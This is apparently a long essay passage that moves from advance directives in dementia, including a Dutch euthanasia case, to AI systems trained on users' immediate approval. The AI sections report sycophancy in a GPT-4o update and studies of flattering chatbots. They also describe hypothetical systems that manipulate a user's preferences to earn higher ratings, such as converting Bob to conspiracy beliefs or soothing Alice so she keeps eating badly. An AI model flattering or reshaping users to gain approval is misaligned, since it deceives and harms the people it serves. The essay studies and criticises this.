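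An experiential interest lapses when the person can no longer have the experience. Nobody would give a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a girl if she would no longer enjoy them. But people can look after the boat for the sailor's sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thinks we can likewise respect a woman's interest in not ending her life in a state she considered degrading. She chose this standard when she was able to, and he holds that living by it remains one of her most important interests even when she no longer understands it. On his view, the antibiotics could give Margo many pleasant days and still be bad for her.

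Suppose Margo's first seventy years had an average well-being of 5, and the antibiotics would give her five more contented years at 3. On the additive view, those years raise the value of her life from 350 to 365. If we judge lives by their average well-being, they lower it from 5 to about 4.9, but then any slightly dull retirement would also make a life worse. For Dworkin to be right about what is good for her, the five years of dementia must reduce the value of the rest of her life by more than 15, presumably by giving her life story the wrong ending. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, doubts that a few senile years at the end can do so much damage to an otherwise successful life.

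Dworkin could rely instead on what Margo wanted for her life as a whole. But if a desire counts only when the person still has it at the time it is fulfilled, as Heathwood thinks, following the directive does not benefit her now. Dworkin could answer that the man who no longer cares for roller coasters changed his mind, whereas Margo lost the ability to have a view.

Dworkin's own account of critical interests raises another problem. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* quotes a passage in which Dworkin says that people who don't share his tastes aren't making a mistake. But he thinks people can be mistaken about critical interests. If so, Margo may have been wrong to think that a happy life with dementia was degrading, and following her directive might not be good for her even by Dworkin's standard.

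### Who can change her mind

Dworkin also argues that we should follow the directive out of respect for Margo's autonomy, whether or not it is good for her. A common reason for letting people make their own decisions is that they usually know best what is good for them. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) admits that this reason gives little support to directives, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. He thinks autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone who cares about the character of her whole life will want some control over its last years, and she has none if her instructions lapse when she becomes demented.

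Dworkin uses an example to show that a later wish doesn't always cancel an earlier one. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while his mind is sound, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But suppose the accident that made him need blood has also left him temporarily deranged, and when he recovers he will be appalled that he was given it. Dworkin thinks the transfusion would then violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it.

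Dworkin denies that the man's future regret is what justifies refusing him the transfusion, because a man of sound mind who begs for blood should get it even if he will regret it tomorrow. This shows that future regret isn't enough to justify ignoring someone's plea, but not that a lack of capacity is enough without the regret. Margo lacks capacity, but she will never recover and be appalled that she is alive.

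Dworkin accepts that respect for the autonomy of a patient with dementia requires doctors to deny her treatment she refused years ago, even if she now pleads for it, although he allows that they may have other good reasons to give it. He limits the argument to patients who made a decision about the situation they are now in, so it doesn't apply just because a family says that their mother was always active and would have hated this.

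### The patient in front of the doctor

The American lawyer Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that a decision about treatment can affect only the present and the future. On this view, it is a pity if Margo's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but her doctor has to decide what will be best for her from now on. Dresser (1995) replied directly to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia*, arguing more cautiously that we should sometimes disregard directives that hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) added that people with dementia are people with disabilities, and that the rest of us have a duty to protect their present interests.

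The argument that nobody can change the past seems hasty, because we can still do some of what people wanted in the past, as the sailor's friends do when they look after his boat. But the boat has no interests of its own, whereas following Margo's directive would deprive her of the painting, the novel and everything else she enjoys.

Dresser also stresses how little people may know when they sign a directive. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong, and we have good reason to think she would have written something else had she known. But she may have known that she could end up cheerful and hated the idea anyway. A lifelong scholar might find it especially humiliating to be delighted by the same page every morning. If Margo wrote "even if I seem happy", we can't set the directive aside as badly informed, and Dresser has to rely on the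 claim that Margo's present interests matter more.

### What Margo still cares about

In a 1999 article, Jaworska accepts that a person's own values should have special authority, but argues that many patients with dementia still have values. She separates the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may care deeply about her family, or believe that people should help each other, yet be too confused to do much about it. Dworkin thinks such a patient has lost the standing to overrule her earlier self, because she can no longer run her own life. Jaworska thinks the patient keeps that standing as long as she still values things, and that her caregivers should help her act on those values.

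This is a strong reply when the patient used to prize her independence and now lives for her daughter's visits. It is harder to apply to Margo, because Firlik doesn't say whether she values painting or only enjoys it. We might find out by watching how she reacts when something goes wrong. If she frets that she has let the art teacher down, she seems to have a standard she wants to meet. If she is just as happy with a biscuit instead, perhaps she only enjoys painting.

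Seana Shiffrin's standard is less demanding. She thinks that controlling one's own experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy, and that we should protect this ability for as long as someone has it. Margo presumably still has it, since she picks up her brush every day. Dworkin's defenders can reply that choosing what to do this morning matters much less than deciding what kind of life to have.

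Jaworska has also argued for treating some patients who no longer value anything. In her view, staying alive is more vital to such a patient than a tidy life story was to the woman who signed the directive, so the patient's interest should take priority. If the woman who signed only mildly preferred to die, the case for treatment is even easier to make.

### Whether she is the same woman

Some philosophers think that dementia weakens the earlier woman's claim because so little connects her with the patient. In the strongest version of this view, which Dresser discussed in 1986, a person whose memories and character are gone no longer exists, and Margo is someone new. The directive would then have no authority, because one person may not order another's death. Dworkin conceded that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if this were true.

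But if Margo is somebody new, her children are visiting a stranger, and it is unclear why the earlier woman's savings should pay for her care. The directive might also still have authority. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested that if the new individual is no longer a person, the earlier person has something like a property right over her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. But Margo can still enjoy painting, so a right over a corpse is a poor model for a right over her.

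McMahan holds that Margo remains one person, but that her earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as psychological connectedness fades. The earlier self's interests then matter less to the patient. McMahan still sides with the earlier self when their interests conflict, because hers belong to the longer, more unified and rational part of the life, and because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on. But Margo seems a poor example of a patient with little to live for.

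Weak connections also reduce how much the earlier woman has at stake. If she had little reason to care what happened to Margo, it is hard to see why Margo's five contented years should count as a disaster in the earlier woman's life. David DeGrazia answers that a person can have strong reason to care about her later self if she sees that self as part of her own story. Jaworska objects that choosing a story can't give anyone such a reason, just as a man couldn't gain a reason to care about a stranger by imagining that the stranger's life was his own.

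### A death in a Dutch nursing home

Since 2002, doctors in the Netherlands have been able to end a patient's life at her request without committing a crime, if they meet certain conditions. The patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, and her suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must consult an independent colleague and report the death for review. If the patient can no longer express her will, a written request she made while competent can replace a spoken one.

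Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the case that tested this rule. In 2016 a geriatrician in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. Her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, so the woman knew much better than most people what that life was like, and she was determined to avoid it.

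Her request was less clear. She first wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home and was "still somewhat competent". A year before her death she changed this to "when I consider the time right". At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now", and she never asked her family doctor to go ahead. After she moved into a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the document. The geriatrician asked the patient several times whether she wanted to die, and she replied that things weren't that bad yet. Another doctor found her cheerful.

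The geriatrician secretly put a sedative in the patient's coffee, with the family's knowledge. The patient drew back when the drip went in, then woke during the injection and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

The review committee accepted that the patient had been suffering unbearably, since suffering doesn't have to be constant. But it found her written request too unclear to act on, and thought the doctor should have stopped when she resisted. A disciplinary board held that people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia, and reprimanded the doctor, who had said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had told her not to. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

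Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case since the law took effect. The District Court cleared the doctor. It reasoned that if the woman had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her document would only have given notice of a later request. It also held that the doctor had no duty to ask a patient with such severe dementia whether she wanted to live.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld this decision and, in a separate ruling, overturned the warning. It held that doctors may interpret a written request using what else they know about the patient's intentions. The request must specifically cover advanced dementia, and if the patient has no unbearable physical suffering, it must also say that she would find the dementia itself unbearable. Doctors must watch for anything she says or does that suggests her condition isn't the one she had in mind.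 The court saw reason for the treating doctor to consult two independent doctors instead of one, and said that the risk of unpredictable behavior could justify giving a sedative beforehand.

The court also held that what a patient says after she has lost the ability to decide about euthanasia doesn't automatically withdraw her earlier request. Dworkin would agree, but he would let a directive govern the care of a contented patient, while the court wouldn't allow euthanasia unless she was suffering.

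Buijsen complains that the court ignored human rights law, including the state's duty to protect people who can't decide freely about their own deaths. He also points out that the law refers to a patient who can't express her will, which read literally describes only someone in a deep coma. That reading would make written requests nearly useless, since people in deep comas probably don't suffer. But the court could have given more weight to what a confused patient says, because an answer like "not now" is clear even if she may not remember the question.

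### Requiring a request and suffering

Doctors rarely act on such requests. Dutch doctors reported 947 euthanasia deaths involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 were based on a written directive. *Jaarverslag 2025*, the latest annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie (the euthanasia review committees), lists 499 dementia cases in 2025. In seven of them, the patient could no longer decide for themselves. The committees reviewed 11 cases in which a written request had replaced a spoken one, including four left over from 2024.

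The committees say the doctor must establish both that the patient is in the state she described and that she is suffering unbearably. The doctor can judge her suffering from how she consistently behaves, for instance. In one of the 11 cases, a woman in her sixties wandered the corridors of a locked ward, crying out and weeping, and no medication calmed her. The doctor found no sign that she objected to dying, and the committee approved the decision.

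She was suffering by any standard. But when the committee explained why her suffering was understandable, it also noted that her greatest fears had come true and that she was in exactly the situation she had never wanted. The committee was therefore judging her present state partly by her earlier values. This does no harm when the patient is so visibly distressed, but in a milder case it might lead a doctor to conclude that a patient is miserable when she is only living a life she used to dread.

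Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld* (2026) describes a patient more like Margo. Her children were pressing a nursing-home doctor for euthanasia because she had a written directive and had never wanted to live like this. The doctor told an adviser from the center that the patient was lying comfortably in bed and that he saw no suffering. The adviser supported his decision.

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 30, 2024, under rules that leave doctors less to interpret. To make one, a person must already have been diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity to consent. With help from a doctor or specialized nurse, she describes in detail the symptoms that should prompt aid in dying, and she signs the request before a notary or witnesses. Before she receives it, two professionals must confirm that she repeatedly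 shows those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably, with no acceptable way to relieve it. If she refuses, they must not go ahead. When these rules took effect, Canada's Criminal Code still didn't permit advance requests, and Quebec told its prosecutors not to charge professionals who followed the provincial law.

In both places, therefore, a patient who is no longer competent can have euthanasia only if she requested it in writing earlier and is suffering now. A contented patient can't have it, even if she wrote a request. This avoids having to choose between Dworkin and Dresser, but only for euthanasia. Margo asked doctors to withhold treatment, and on the usual legal view they should do so however happy she is.

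The law treats the two requests differently because a patient may refuse almost any treatment but can't require a doctor to kill her. That reason is strongest when the patient understands that she will die without the antibiotics and can still ask for them. Margo can do neither, and she loses the same five years whether a doctor gives her an injection or leaves her pneumonia untreated.

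## AI systems trained on what users like at the moment

Margo's doctor at least had a document stating what she once wanted for her life. A company that trains a chatbot usually knows only what its users clicked, chose or rated, often within seconds of reading an answer.

### From a rating to a training signal

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further on people's judgments. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to build a second model, which gives every answer a score r, commonly by the rule

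ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B) = r(A) − r(B)

If 73% of people prefer A, for example, its score is about 1 point higher. The chatbot then generates many answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to quit his job after a quarrel with his boss. The chatbot could praise him for knowing his own worth or ask how he will pay the rent. If most raters prefer the praise, training makes the chatbot more likely to praise the next person who asks, even though nobody finds out whether the first man is glad he quit.

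Recommender systems, which choose the next post or video to show, have mostly learned from clicks and viewing time. A click records what someone wanted before seeing the item, while raters who compare two AI answers judge them after reading both. These raters look back over only a minute or so, much as a patient rates a colonoscopy that has just ended. They may also be strangers who will never be affected by the advice.

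Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers focus too narrowly on immediate preferences and neglect what happens to users later. Users' immediate judgments are good enough for many purposes. A cook, for example, can tell at once whether a recipe is clear. But these judgments are a poor guide when the answer that pleases people now differs from the one that helps them later.

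### An update that users liked at first

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's answers flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

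The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is only moderate evidence that training on users' approval caused the problem.

The episode is better evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The sycophancy became obvious within two days of wider use, possibly because many more people were using the model rather than because the users in the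 original test changed their minds.

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Two earlier theoretical works suggest that this remedy may not be enough.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The host does this because he assumes that people want whatever they consume, not out of greed.

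In their model, a user looks at one item after another. She has an impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. This happens with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item but gives up W by not doing something else, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Its interest therefore lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p). This gives

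session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

where welfare means how much better off the visit makes her, as her reflective self sees it. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the averages are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
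| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

If p goes any higher, a visit would make her worse off, so her reflective self stays away. A platform that tries to make sessions as long as possible will therefore raise p until its users gain nothing from visiting. But sessions would also have doubled to 20 items if the platform had kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.95 by making the content more interesting, and her welfare would then have been 20. The platform can't tell from session length whether it has raised p or q.

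Moreish content can raise welfare if it is also more enjoyable. If v is 2 + 0.4p, for example, welfare rises from 10 to 11 as p increases from 0 to 0.5, then falls as p increases further.

The model counts only the reflective self's welfare, so Sugden's objection to siding with the saver who makes the plan applies here too. One could add the impulsive self's pleasure, which would make long sessions look better, but the platform would still have to know how much to add. The model also fits a stream of videos better than a chatbot, because a person who stops to rate an answer is not acting only on impulse.

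### A system that changes what its user wants

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user's two selves as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, suppose instead that the system's own actions can change what the user wants. In one example, a system can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob hates the idea and rates the first showing at −100. Once he believes, he rates each further showing at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, two showings also total 0, and three total 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has at least three rounds.

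Bykvist's way of scoring a changing life is similar, because it counts what a person thinks of each part of life while living it. Bykvist wasn't recommending manipulating people to raise their scores. But if such a sum measured how well Bob's life went, converting him would be good for him. People who can't accept that have a reason to doubt the measure.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that developers might give a system:

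| Goal | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores everything the user objected to earlier |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can lock in early views, or produce a life the later user hates |
| Natural shifts | The user's at each moment, as it would have been without the system | Gives up on helping the user's values improve, and can still reward unwanted influence |
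| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how the user's values develop | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic | The user's right now, ignoring all later moments | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less useful |
| Privileged | That of one set of values which the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the values |
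| Unambiguous improvement | That of every set of values the user could come to have | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

The initial goal can harm a user, even though a system pursuing it gains nothing by changing the user's values, since it will ignore the new ones. Carroll and colleagues show this by adapting Parfit's example of the would-be poet. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets.

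The last goal resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule for savers, which ranks two options only when a person's choices never conflict. This requirement makes the goal safe, but it also means that the rule often can't rank the options. The Bob who believes in conspiracies disagrees with the Bob who doesn't about everything the system could do, so the system has to leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues think RLHF is closest to the final goal, because people judge an answer only after reading it, when a persuasive answer may already have changed what they want. They don't claim that developers intend this influence.

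Their argument also bears on OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction. Optimizing over a longer period helps when the harm eventually shows up in users' ratings. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but later loses users' trust, and YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods partly to avoid it. But a longer period also gives a system more time to benefit from changing the user. In the example with Bob, the system gained from converting him when there were three rounds but not when there were two.

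### Real changes of mind and random ones

The formal models assume that a new rating reflects a new preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral judgments are. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, with 60 choices in each session. Six choices appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, answers to the same choice varied on average between 6% and 20% of the time. Answers varied most when the choice was hard.

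Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule as they went along, while others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier judgment, the later one, an average or none of them. They think the answer depends on why the person changed. A later judgment is therefore not necessarily better than an earlier one, since a woman who approves of an answer on Monday and dislikes it on Thursday may have learned something in between or may have slept badly.

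Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further than Carroll and colleagues. They hold that people form their preferences partly through using technology, so no system can simply serve existing preferences. They also distinguish momentary wants from goals, identities and values, which may conflict. In their view, developers should regulate how a system influences the way a person's values develop. For example, changes in those values should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection.

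This describes the problem better than a list of fixed preferences does, and it allows for teachers and therapists, who are supposed to change people. But the conditions are hard to apply, because a system that can change what Bob wants can probably also change what he endorses on reflection.

### What researchers have found so far

These arguments matter in practice only if immediate approval and later welfare diverge. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) is the best-known evidence that they might. Across 11 language models, it found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than other people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided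 with the poster in 51% of cases.

In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. If developers train chatbots on such ratings, the chatbots will endorse users' actions more often.

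The study had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral answers as quiet agreement. They measured what people intended to do, but not what happened to the friendship. An apology may also be the right thing to do without being good for the person who makes it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral version. The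 sycophantic group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People with the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, felt about as well understood by other people, and were no less humble about their own opinions. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot making people reconsider.

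Advice can also make little difference to well-being. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The trial found no significant lasting effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. This is reassuring about the average user, but the advice may still have helped some people and hurt others, and two weeks is too short to find out whether leaving a job was wise.

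*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when the advice came with poor reasons.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot aloud were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users.

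People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished lonelier and more dependent on it than people who used it less, even after the researchers controlled for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. This does not show that longer use caused the difference, because the researchers assigned people to a type of chatbot and a type of conversation, not to an amount of time. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. If longer use does cause loneliness, a company that trains its chatbot to increase use is also training it in a way that makes users lonelier.

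Help that people like at the moment may also keep them from developing a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that would supply the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, they took the chatbot away without warning and set three more. People could skip problems without penalty, so skipping showed how readily they gave up.

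| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak students with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solving problems shrank but remained. The gap in skipping problems in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

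How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had a chatbot. People chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. Still, Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high school students who practiced with GPT-4 did worse without it, and a tutor designed to guide them reduced the loss.

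Losing a skill doesn't always reduce well-being. Someone who will always have a calculator may be no worse off for being slow at fractions. Denton and colleagues give a more worrying example from a year-long study. AI made cancer specialists more productive at first, but they gradually lost the expertise they needed to notice when the AI was wrong. As with going to the gym, the effort that makes one session less pleasant may improve later ones.

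The evidence suggests that people often prefer answers that do them no lasting good, and sometimes even slightly harmful ones. None of these experiments found a large fall in general well-being, and none lasted longer than four weeks.

### Asking for the verdict later

One remedy is to keep using people's ratings but collect them after the consequences are known. Waiting for the consequences is slow, so developers could simulate them instead. Suppose a customer wants a television with a certain feature, and a shopping assistant implies that a cheap one has it. A rater who sees only this answer may be pleased with it. In a simulation, a language model would predict that the customer is likely to take the television home and find the feature missing, and the rater would judge the answer with that outcome in mind.

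Training on such verdicts should reward misleading answers less often, because the rater would no longer have to guess their consequences. The method suits purchases, which soon turn out well or badly. It is much less useful to the man who wants to quit his job, because nobody can simulate his next two years with any confidence. He could also misjudge the decision afterwards, just as a saver's regret about a fiesta may be mistaken.

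Denton and colleagues propose a broader program they call long-horizon alignment. They want developers to track how AI use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency over months and years, then turn the results into training goals. They don't offer a method for doing so, and they openly acknowledge what is missing.

Platforms that use recommender systems learned years ago that clicks were misleading and began to optimize for long-term value. But they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, and people also come back to things they find hard to stop using. OpenAI could make the same mistake if it judged long-term satisfaction by subscription renewals.

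Better measures exist, such as diaries and repeated surveys, but they are slow and expensive. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so by the end of a year-long study, the version tested would no longer have been in use. Detecting small effects also requires very large studies. Researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations. That means about 400 people per group for an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction, and about 40,000 for an effect a tenth of that size.

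A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many. It could randomly assign them to different versions of a model to find out which version left them better off, whatever else was going on in their lives. But training has to reward particular answers, and a person who feels worse after a year has read thousands of them, so it is hard to tell which ones contributed. Denton and colleagues list this problem among the main obstacles. For now, long studies seem more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for training it.

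### Comfort that people choose

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Perhaps the people who preferred the sycophantic one knew what they were getting. A widow who wants comfort tonight isn't making a mistake, and a company that denied it to her because of a 0.19-point difference in a survey would be paternalistic.

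Denton and colleagues accept that this is a danger, especially as people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. They don't want to replace users' immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for them. But a company can't stay neutral, because it has to train its chatbot to answer in some way, and most people will probably keep the default.

An AI system could let users decide in advance how it should respond to them. The man with the difficult boss might ask his chatbot, on a calm day, to question him whenever he sounds angry. This is a commitment device like the locked savings account, and it is just as hard to know when to release him from it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order her a burger. She may be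 giving in to a moment's temptation, or she may have decided that she was being too strict. The assistant could reasonably remind her of her rule and make her wait an hour, which is a small inconvenience if she has really changed her mind.

### Approval that the system helped to produce

Suppose developers could easily ask every user, a year later, whether they were glad of the help they got. A system could score well either by helping users or by changing them so that they are glad of whatever they got. In another version of Alice's story, her assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She goes on eating badly and ends up truly content, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified by the outcome.

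Deborah's case shows that people can't always choose by asking what they will be glad of, since she would be glad of whichever child she had. Alice's case is worse because the assistant is trained on what users like and can influence what the later Alice likes. Giving some weight to the earlier Alice, as Pettigrew's averaging would, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the assistant can still raise the average by making the later Alice more enthusiastic.

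We might ask instead what Alice would have thought if she had never used the assistant. Nobody can observe that, and advertisements for burgers might have shaped her views just as much in that case. A good tutor would also get no credit under this standard for a student who comes to love music only because of the lessons.

It seems more promising to ask how she came to change her mind, as we did with the nobleman. If the assistant showed her good new test results, she has a reason her earlier self would have accepted. If it reassured her only because reassured users give higher ratings, her contentment is very weak evidence that it helped her. Unlike Alice, the music student also asked to be changed.

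Developers could tell users how a system had influenced them before asking whether they approved. Alice might well be angry to learn why her assistant had stopped mentioning vegetables. Bob is a harder case, because he may learn how the system converted him and be grateful that it showed him what he now believes is the truth. To discount his approval, the developers would have to say that his new beliefs are false, and they would need evidence for that from a source other than Bob.
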